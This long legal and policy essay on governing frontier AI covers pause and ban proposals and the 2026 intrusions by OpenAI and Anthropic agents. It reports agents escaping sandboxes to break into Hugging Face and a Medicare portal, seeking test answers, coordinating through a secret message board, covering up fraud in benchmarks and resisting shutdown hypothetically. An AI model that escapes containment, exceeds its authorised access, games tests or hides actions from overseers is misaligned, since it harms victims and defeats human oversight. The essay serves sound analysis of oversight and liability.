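Kaminski wants governments to use more of the tools of risk regulation. They could require a fail-safe mode, so that a system stops or hands over to a person when it meets unfamiliar conditions. They could also grant a licence for limited use and extend it as evidence accumulates. For example, the Lyon company might first supply its model to 50 electricity traders, with a cap on how much they could bid. Kaminski also discusses "unlawfulness by default", a proposal by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale under which developers of some systems would have to show, before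 release, that the systems are not harmful.

Under the present laws, a company can usually release a model if tests reveal no serious danger. Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal would require the company to have positive evidence of safety first, so uncertainty about the model would delay its release. This rule is more cautious for a system with unknown abilities, but it could keep useful products off the market for years if nobody agreed on what evidence was sufficient.

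Kaminski would also keep tort law as a supplement to regulation, because lawsuits can expose documents that a regulator never saw. Scherer's scheme similarly backs certification with liability.

### Voluntary commitments

Companies can adopt and abandon thresholds faster than legislatures can. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change was lawful, and nobody outside the company could prevent it.

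In September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but AP describes it as voluntary. Companies may still take such accords seriously, since customers, staff and courts can hold a broken promise against them. But a voluntary rule is weakest when following it would mean losing to competitors, which is also when a threshold is most likely to matter.

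### Slowing the frontier

In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing so fast that work on safety could not keep up. He set out a legislative proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists its five principles:

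- compulsory risk assessments, including before companies train a model or use it internally
- independent tests, with a power to block unacceptably dangerous models
- embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's
- a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can develop its own successor without human involvement
- a regulator's power to stop training or release above certain capability thresholds if safeguards have not kept up

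The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. If a company took 120 days to build each model and immediately used it to build the next, it would complete about three a year. A 90-day wait after each model would reduce that to about 1.7, while the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted on its own would reduce it to about 2.7. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

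These proposals would fill several gaps in the state laws, which don't let an official block a model solely because it is dangerous. But they depend on the same tests. A regulator can hold back a model above a capability threshold only if somebody has measured the capability. The waiting period depends less on good measurement, because it applies even when testers find nothing, and it gives people time to notice something they had not thought to test.

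Amodei opposes a complete pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks people can build it safely. Congressman Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he sees little advantage in other companies copying them while they race.

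### Attempts to define a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence* in late 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Chesterman reports that about 68,000 people had signed it. He notes that governments have drawn similar red lines around human cloning and biological and chemical weapons.

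Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have tried to ban superintelligence by law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition would cover human-level AI. A prosecutor might argue that it also covers some current systems, which already match professionals at forecasting and outperform them at persuasion.

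The version introduced in September is narrower. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it refers to AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Some people who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both the House and Senate bills remain in committee.

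Even this definition would be hard to apply. A court would have to decide whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist, and how to count fields, since a system might win prizes in mathematics but be unable to run a laboratory. American courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, so the drafters have a strong reason to be exact. The definition also describes a finished system, so nobody could confirm that a system met it without building and testing what the law forbids.

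The bill therefore adds an earlier trigger. It would pause development of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written safety rules. According to The Standard, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause. Without an exception, that might stop a developer from retraining a model to correct a dangerous fault. After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, and the department could order a dangerous model off the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

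A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, sets a lower limit. It would ban training above 10^24 operations and place even modest clusters of advanced chips under international monitoring. By the same estimate, training DeepSeek's R1 took about three times that many operations.

Lawmakers could also restrict data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. Inspectors can check for construction without having to measure how intelligent an AI system is. But the moratorium would also block centres meant for harmless uses, and developers could still train more powerful models in existing ones.

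### The case for acting first

Supporters of a ban argue that some mistakes cannot be corrected. If a system became able to defeat attempts to control it, as Chesterman imagines, courts and regulators might be unable to intervene later. Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions therefore supports a pause, since a government can end one that proves unnecessary.

Arbel and colleagues make a more moderate argument for precaution. They accept that AI may bring enormous benefits, but both the benefits and the harms are uncertain, and the worst possible harms include human extinction. They conclude that governments should regulate AI as a technology, from the research stage onwards, instead of waiting to regulate each use. Their argument supports early oversight but does not by itself require a ban.

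The arithmetic resembles the Hand formula. If a year's delay costs society B and reduces the chance of a catastrophe costing L by p, the delay is worthwhile when p × L is greater than B. With a loss of $10 trillion and a delay costing $500 billion, p would have to exceed 5 percentage points. Supporters of a pause can point to Amodei, who according to AP has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, but he didn't estimate p, the amount by which a one-year pause would lower that chance. If researchers learned nothing useful in the year, the pause would only postpone the danger.

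The most direct objection to a ban is the loss of benefits. Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease for which a cure appeared a few years later. If AI could speed up medical research by a year, many people might die because of a year's pause, though most would never know it had affected them. Supporters can answer that a ban limited to superintelligence would still allow narrower medical systems. That answer works for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but it is weaker if the most useful system for medical research turns out to be a very capable general-purpose model.

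Verification is also difficult. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Large AI training runs are easier to detect because they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But chips can cross borders, and companies can rent them remotely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that American officials issued a rule in November to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Better training methods would make runs even easier to hide by reducing the number of chips needed.

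Chesterman warns that a prohibition may drive the work underground or abroad. The Sanders bill directs the American government to seek international agreements, but its domestic ban would take effect without waiting for them. Critics object that the United States would give up its lead to China. The seriousness of that risk depends partly on how far ahead American companies are and whether China would also agree to stop. China might agree if it shared the fear of losing control.

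Domestic law can deal with only part of this rivalry. Anthropic's revised policy no longer commits it to pause when a competitor is close behind. A federal pause would remove that problem between American companies by stopping all of them at once, but it could not stop a laboratory in Shanghai. Supporters therefore still need either a treaty with inspections or a reason to think that a pause by the United States alone is safer than racing.

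## How authorities responded to the AI intrusions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by leading developers broke into other organisations' computers without being instructed to. No ban or pause was in force, and officials had to respond with laws written for human intruders. Most computer crimes depend on what a person intended, and few laws require whoever caused a break-in to report it.

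### The intrusions

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models, chiefly an unreleased research model, were running with reduced safeguards. They got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the test's solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to such tests. METR analysed the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

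The Australian intrusion came a few weeks earlier, while an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

Other developers had similar problems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

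### Who knew, and when

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 9–13 July | 19 June (18 June in California) |
| OpenAI learned of it | About 20 July | By 12 August |
| Victim learned of it | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out that its own agents were to blame when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

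The Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for almost two months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the message the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

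### Inquiries and lawsuits

The Australian government ordered a rapid review in September. OpenAI published an apology on 29 September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into AI. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and promised a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose penalties. The government plans to introduce the necessary bill in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them.

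Nobody in Australia has faced charges. Police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

In the United States, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI in August, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in early September. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

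The attack led to two lawsuits. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public-interest law group sued on 29 September, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants a court to prevent further hacking and that OpenAI calls the case meritless.

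California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants financial penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to remove the danger. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Both lawsuits are civil.

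In Europe, the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models until 2 August, about three weeks after the attack.

### Whose intention counts?

HeadTopics reports that the agent in the Medicare case broke no current Australian law. Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), relaying the Associated Press, reports that it is unclear whether the access was illegal. The second account is safer to rely on because no prosecutor has taken the question to court.

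Under Australia's Criminal Code, causing unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if the person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, similarly punishes someone who "intentionally" gains access without authorisation. An AI agent is not a person in law, so its goals do not count. The employees who started the Medicare run apparently wanted figures on medical spending, so although the agent broke in, no human seems to have had the guilty mind these laws require.

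*United States v. Morris* (1991) was an early American case about a program that exceeded its author's plans. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had expected and crashed computers across the country. The court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to do damage. OpenAI could argue that its own case is different because it tried to keep its agents isolated and never intended them to enter anyone else's system.

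It is also hard to say what a company knows when it runs agents on a huge scale. Suppose a developer runs agents two billion times a year and 80 of those runs end in an intrusion. Each run has a one in 25 million chance of causing an intrusion, so an engineer who starts one can reasonably expect no trouble, but the company can be almost certain that some of next year's runs will cause one. Criminal courts usually focus on the particular act. A construction firm may be almost certain that some of its workers will die over several decades, but nobody would say it intended to kill them. A prosecutor would have a better case against a developer that saw agents escape from a particular test and kept running it unchanged.

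Australian prosecutors could also rely on the Criminal Code, which allows a court to infer a company's intention from a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. They would still have to persuade the court that the employees who ran the agent caused the access, and that the culture tolerated breaking into computers, not just carelessness about safety.

The Australian review's eighth recommendation asks officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop harmful conduct by a model they developed. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

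Under a similar offence in Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. But that offence requires a person to commit bribery, so an AI version would have to define harmful conduct without referring to what the model intended. Edison points out in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that the Australian government has not decided how much a company must have known, or how careless it must have been, to be liable.

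### Conduct outside instructions

OpenAI says the Medicare agent "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". If the agent had been an employee, the lack of authorisation might not have protected the company. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a bus driver disobeyed his employer's written orders not to obstruct other buses, and blocked and overturned a rival's bus. The employer was still liable because the driver was doing his job, however badly. The Medicare agent was likewise trying to complete its research task.

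But employers' liability covers the acts of people, and the Third Restatement of Agency treats computer programs as tools of their users. The public-interest group's slogan therefore relies partly on two meanings of "agent", since software that engineers call an agent is not automatically one in law.

However, treating the software as a tool does not excuse its owner. Under negligence law, a court would examine the company's decisions about what to test, how to isolate it and who should watch. California's nuisance claim also concerns the company's own conduct. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing the danger. What OpenAI knew about its agents before July is therefore likely to matter, although the state need not prove that anyone intended the attack.

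### One intruder or 700?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a woman who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up her home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell her that her network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AI systems no longer exist, and the operators of the others deny responsibility.

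Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks for the law. "Thin" identification links each action to a human or company behind it. "Thick" identification sorts the AI systems themselves into separate, lasting actors with their own goals. Courts would need thick identification to penalize the systems directly.

Thin identification was enough in the Hugging Face attack because every agent belonged to OpenAI. A court deciding who should pay would not need to separate the 700 agents that joined the attack from the 500 that did not. Even so, OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to connect its agents to it. Investigators would have had a much harder job if the agents had belonged to five companies, or if an anonymous user had been running a freely available model.

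The number of actors could still affect the size of a penalty. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the Hugging Face attack were one violation, each entity would owe $2,500. Counting the 700 agents separately would raise that to $1.75 million, and counting each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered would raise it to $44 million. A court may instead count the company's unsafe tests or misleading statements, because the lawsuit is about how OpenAI runs its business. Any of these sums would be small for OpenAI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told the Guardian that it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough, and that the people in charge should face criminal liability.

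### Whether anyone had to report

According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that reporting such a breach was currently voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it. Data breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to report the breach. This makes sense when the intruder is a criminal, who is unlikely to come forward, but works badly when the intruder belongs to a known company that has detailed records of the break-in and the victim has noticed nothing.

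California's 15-day reporting rule was already in force, but it might not have covered either event. Under the rule, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare intrusion and emailed Services Australia 83 days after it happened. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, like the forthcoming ones in New York and Illinois, would have saved about 26 days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54. The government also lost time because the warning went to a general inbox, so it needs a contact point with staff on duty.

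EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that, under the Australian recommendations, the government would consider a time limit for reporting, but the recommendations do not set one or give a start date. They also include protection for companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses. This would weaken the incentive to stay quiet, but if the protection were too generous, a careless company could escape penalties by disclosing quickly.

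If California is right, voluntary disclosure has been incomplete. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks.

### Unforeseeable, or badly contained?

The people involved were surprised. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented". OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack a real company, and said they acted without malice while trying to solve the test (Fortune, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated through a secret message board, which few people would have predicted. The Medicare case is stronger evidence of surprise, because a break-in is much harder to foresee from a request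 for spending figures than from a hacking test.

OpenAI ran the July test to measure whether its models could break into computers. CyberScoop's report *OpenAI* says that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that models were escaping from their test environments. OpenAI's technical report says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Bonta calls the attack a "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

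Warning signs are easier to recognise after an accident, and a fair judgement would require knowing how many similar alerts proved harmless. Independent evidence is also limited, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. However, the most damaging facts come from OpenAI's own report, and the company had little reason to exaggerate its failings. The evidence on the July attack points more strongly to poor containment than to an unforeseeable ability. OpenAI could have seen that models skilled at breaking into computers might break out of a weak test environment, even without predicting the message board or that Hugging Face would be the target.

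The July attack therefore does little to support the claim that law cannot anticipate AI. The developer could foresee the general danger, and legislators could have required secure testing and prompt reports without knowing how a particular model would misbehave. The Medicare case supports the claim somewhat better, at least until OpenAI had seen agents escaping from other tasks. A "failure to prevent" offence would not entirely remove the difficulty, because a court would still have to ask what the company could have expected before deciding which steps were reasonable.

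A later incident suggests that detecting a problem is not enough either. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that the company's systems detected this within minutes, but that the training run continued for two more hours before a person intervened. If so, OpenAI could stop the run but had not arranged to do so quickly. A regulator could correct that by requiring an automatic shutdown.

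## Applying law to the AI system itself

Officials responded to the intrusions of 2026 by pursuing OpenAI, because an AI agent has no legal duties of its own. Some scholars want the law to apply to the system as well, either by threatening it with consequences or by guiding how developers build it. If a system reliably obeyed the law, nobody would have to predict every illegal act it might otherwise commit.

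### Subjects, users and makers of law

Kolt expects AI agents to become subjects of law, users of law, and makers and enforcers of law. He illustrates the first two roles with a start-up whose founder leaves most of the work to agents. One agent copies material from websites for market research and may break the sites' terms of service. No law is addressed to the agent, but its conduct either complies with the rules or breaks them, so in practice it is a subject of law.

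The same agent uses law when it signs a contract to buy data that it cannot find publicly. If the seller failed to deliver, the agent might try to sue. Courts do not let software bring a claim, but Kolt points out that the agent could hire a person to help, and several websites already let AI agents hire people.

His example of AI as a lawmaker has already happened. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. An agent that watched traffic cameras and issued fines would be enforcing law.

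### Threatening a machine

The nineteenth-century English philosopher John Austin described laws as commands that a sovereign backs with the threat of punishment. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences for himself.

Holmes's bad man treats a fine as a price. Suppose breaking a rule earns him £3,000, the fine is £50,000 and inspectors catch 2% of offenders. His expected fine is £1,000, so he breaks the rule. The government can deter him by raising the fine above £150,000 or catching more than 6% of offenders.

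If an AI agent broke the law, officials could disable it, bar it from certain activities, confiscate its assets, modify it or destroy it. Kolt sees three difficulties. Developers may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business, and a system more capable than people may be impossible to disable. The threat of sanctions also may not deter an agent, because its motives may be quite unlike those of a person or a company. Nobody knows whether the prospect of deletion would affect an agent's conduct, particularly if a thousand identical copies would keep running.

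A legislature could deal with developers' reluctance by requiring a shutdown mechanism, as it requires brakes on cars, though that would not help with a system nobody could disable. Deterrence may matter less for AI agents than for people, because retraining can change an agent's behaviour whether or not the agent anticipated it. But officials can order retraining only after they notice the offence. If a capable agent reduced its chance of being caught from 2% to 0.1%, the fine in the example would have to exceed £3 million to deter it.

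### Hart's alternative

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that Austin and Holmes had left out people who accept the law. Some drivers, for example, stop at a red light at three in the morning with no camera or other car in sight. They regard the light as a reason to stop, and they would criticise themselves or anyone else for driving through it. Hart called this attitude the "internal point of view".

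Kolt sees two advantages in an agent that treated rules this way. It would obey them without the threat of sanctions, and it might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. He considers it an open question whether anyone can build such an agent, since developers still struggle to make agents follow ordinary instructions reliably.

Legislators can probably leave aside the philosophical question of whether a machine can accept a rule in the way a person does. They need an agent that behaves the same way when nobody is checking. Ordinary tests may not establish this, because models can often detect that they are being tested.

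### Law-following AI and legal alignment

Two overlapping research programmes are trying to build agents that obey the law. In "Law-Following AI" (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing agents to obey human laws, and consider amending the law so that it imposes duties on the agents themselves. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe a wider field with three approaches:

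- Developers can use the content of law as a target. An agent building a website would check the licence of each image before using it.
- They can borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation. A system told to "respect privacy" would consider the purpose of the instruction and how similar cases came out.
- They can copy legal relationships. A financial assistant would act within limits its client had set, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when its instructions were unclear, as a human agent must.

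The main argument for using law is its legitimacy. Developers currently write the documents that guide their models' behaviour, with little public involvement, whereas elected legislatures make statutes and courts test them in real disputes. In early 2026 Kolt noted that the "hard constraints" in Anthropic's constitution for Claude did not include complying with the law. OpenAI's equivalent document requires its models to comply with applicable laws.

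Kolt and colleagues present legal compliance as a minimum, because much harmful conduct is legal. They also stress that compliance would not excuse developers from liability or give AI systems any rights.

A developer could begin by adding more statutes, judgments and compliance manuals to a model's training text. This would teach the model about the law but would not make it obey. The developer would then write legal compliance into the document that guides later training, and have people or another model reward answers and actions that conform to it. Once the model was in use, a search tool could find the current law and a separate filter could block actions that appeared illegal. When the law changes, the developer can update a search tool or filter more quickly and cheaply than it can retrain the model.

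Someone must also decide which country's law applies. If a user in Dublin asks an agent running on a computer in Virginia to email customers in Berlin, the agent may have to consider three sets of rules. Lawyers have principles for resolving such conflicts, but the agent would have to apply them before sending the email.

### How well current agents comply

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents obey a simple law when they can do so and still complete their task. Each agent had to choose an image for a website, merchandise or an investor presentation from 100 copyrighted photographs and 100 free ones that looked similar. A notice in each file's data gave its copyright status, and the agent had a tool for reading it. There was always a suitable free image.

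The researchers tested 11 models released by December 2025 and gave equivalent tasks to 176 people without legal training. Some instructions did not mention copyright, some asked the agent to respect it, some said the job was urgent, and some said it was urgent and licences did not matter. The table shows how often people and three of the models chose a copyrighted image, averaged over the three tasks.

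| | Neutral | Told to respect copyright | Urgent | Told not to worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

An agent that ignored the notices and chose by appearance would pick a copyrighted image about half the time, and the agents did only a little better than that in the neutral condition. A reminder greatly reduced violations, which shows that the agents could comply. But even with the reminder, the best models chose a copyrighted image in about one run in ten, while nearly all the people complied.

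People and the open-weight models, such as Llama, became less careful when told not to worry about licences, but every proprietary model became more careful than under neutral instructions. Hui and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning licences may have prompted the proprietary models to consider them.

The researchers also examined 100 violations by three models. In about 45%, the agent never read the notice. In about 25%, it read the notice but used the image anyway, sometimes because it assumed the user had already obtained the rights and sometimes because it lost track of which images it had ruled out. It recognised the legal risk and put the user's wishes first in only about 10%. Most of these failures look like carelessness, which better tools and checklists could reduce. They are weak evidence of whether a much more capable agent would break the law deliberately.

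Other tests have put agents under more pressure. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gave 12 models the same rules and found compliance rates from 43.5% to 89.5%. An agent abandoned the rule when a manager with a tight budget asked it to save money. Some models treated a rule as binding however it was worded, which is roughly what Hart's account requires. Others complied only when the costs and benefits favoured it, like Holmes's bad man.

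*I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that agents covered up fraud and violent crime in tests that set a company's interests against the law. An agent can therefore be dangerous because it is too loyal to its employer, and making it more obedient to users could increase the danger.

An agent given the text of the law may still break it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave agents harmless requests that they could carry out in ways that broke EU law. Supplying the relevant regulation helped but did not ensure full compliance. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) attributes such failures to how developers measure success. Most tests reward an agent for finishing a task regardless of how it does so, and agents learn to neglect rules that the tests don't score.

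### Maximum profit, legally

The security researcher Bruce Schneier imagined giving an AI system all the world's laws and financial information, and telling it to make as much profit as it legally could. He expected it to find many new loopholes, some "simply beyond human comprehension", so that people would never realise what was happening.

For example, a country might tax gains on shares at 40% if the owner sells within a year and at 20% after that. The system could arrange 300 contracts in 12 countries that pay the owner and remove all the risk on day ten, while the legal sale takes place a year later. Every contract is lawful, and an inspector who looks at any one of them sees nothing unusual.

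The threat of penalties would not stop this, because the system has broken no enforceable rule and nobody has noticed. An agent that respected the purpose of the tax law would reject the scheme. But this agent was told to maximise profit, and human tax advisers look for loopholes every day. Kolt and colleagues concede that such an agent would not necessarily differ much from a lawyer working hard for a client. A developer would have to decide how much more scrupulous than a lawyer its agent should be.

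Courts can already look past the form of a transaction. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer had set up a company for a few days solely to pass shares through it at a lower tax rate. The US Supreme Court ruled against her because the transaction was not the kind of reorganisation Congress had in mind. But the tax authority had noticed the scheme and could explain it to the judges, which might not be possible with the 300 contracts.

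Disclosure rules would help officials find the loopholes that AI agents exploit. Since 2004 Britain has required promoters of certain tax avoidance schemes to report them to the tax authority. A similar rule could require an agent's operator to report any new arrangement whose main benefit was a lower tax bill, with an explanation that an inspector could check. Governments could also have their own AI systems look for loopholes in draft laws, as software companies pay people to look for security flaws. Neither method would find every loophole, but officials would no longer have to spot them all unaided.

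### Laws written for people

An AI agent could follow the letter and purpose of every law and still cause harm, because legislators assumed people would be the ones acting. Freedom of information laws, for example, let anyone ask a public body for documents. Suppose a city office can answer 200 requests a week. If 50,000 residents each had an agent that sent one lawful, reasonable request a week, the office would need almost five years to answer the first week's requests.

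Many rules also refer to human qualities, such as reasonable care or a guilty mind. Lawyers could define equivalents for machines, such as the care expected of a "reasonable robot". Alternatively, developers could design agents to avoid anything that would be illegal if a person did it. California and New York use wording like this to describe some of the risks that developers must address. This approach avoids the question of whether the agent is legally responsible, but not the difficulty over intention that the Medicare intrusion raised.

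Perfect obedience to the law could cause problems too. A self-driving car that never broke a traffic law would not speed to get a dying passenger to hospital, though most people would excuse a human driver who did. Some laws are also deeply unjust. Kolt and colleagues say a properly aligned system would refuse to carry out laws supporting genocide or slavery. They admit that a system free to choose which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law, and mention international human rights as a possible guide.

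Law already governs companies and governments, which can do far more than any individual. This is some comfort, though Kolt calls law's record with them "mixed". Companies have found many loopholes, but legislatures have written new rules for them, including competition and securities law. AI agents may need new rules too, such as a limit on automated requests to public offices.

### Making an AI system a legal person

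Legal personality would let an AI system own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Supporters of the idea hope it would close gaps in liability. For example, if a self-driving car injured someone and no human was at fault, the victim could claim against the car. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

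Legislatures could grant AI systems legal personality. They already treat companies as persons, and some countries have extended the status to temples and rivers. But Chesterman argues that personality for AI would help its creators escape blame. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, could tell a victim to claim against the car, which owns nothing. He rejects the comparison with companies because courts can trace a company's decisions to the people who made them, while even an AI system's makers may be unable to explain what it does. Courts sometimes hold owners liable for using a company to commit fraud, and he expects legal personality for AI to create similar opportunities for abuse.

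An AI system does not need to be a legal person to do business, because laws on electronic transactions already recognise contracts that software makes for its user. Instead of granting personhood, Chesterman would make AI decisions easier to trace, impose strict duties of oversight on people, and require financial security for potential harm.

For the longer term, he sketches four options:

- **Human exclusivity.** A statute would reserve legal personality for human beings and their institutions, so that judges could not gradually extend it.
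- **Prohibition.** The law would make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines.
- **Functional recognition.** In limited areas, such as trading or logistics, a system could act on a person's behalf but never in its own name, and liability would pass to the people behind it.
- **Adaptive governance.** An international charter would coordinate national rules, so that no country upset the others by granting or refusing recognition alone.

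Functional recognition is close to what the law on electronic contracts already does, so it would be the easiest to adopt. Chesterman would reconsider full legal personality if a system showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability, but he sees no evidence of these qualities so far.

The legal scholar Lawrence Solum argued in 1992 that the test for letting an AI system serve as a trustee should be whether it can do the job. *Artificially Intelligent Law* (Solum, 2019) retells his example of a program that helps a human trustee manage money for beneficiaries. The program becomes a better investor than the trustee, and clients begin to require the trustee to follow its advice. Eventually a client wants to appoint the program alone, to save the trustee's fee and avoid the risk of theft. Solum sees good reason to let the program hold the office if it can do everything a trustee does.

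Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, argue that letting AI systems own property and enforce contracts could make people safer. If an AI system has its own goals and expects people to shut it down whatever it does, it has little to lose by resisting them. With these rights, it might gain more from continuing to trade with people than from fighting them, and people would have a similar reason to keep it running. Ownership would also give courts something to confiscate, which would make sanctions more credible.

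Legislators could answer Chesterman's point about the car with no money by requiring every AI person to carry insurance and making its manufacturer pay any shortfall. But the victim could then sue the manufacturer, so legal personality would add little. Chesterman has the stronger argument about compensation as long as developers are easy to find and able to pay.

The safety argument, which concerns more independent systems, is weak on enforcement. A contract reassures both sides only if a court can hold both to it. If the system can defy the court, people are relying on its continued interest in trading with them, which may end once it no longer needs them. Kolt adds that legal rights helped companies gain enough power to shape the law in their favour, and that AI systems could do the same.

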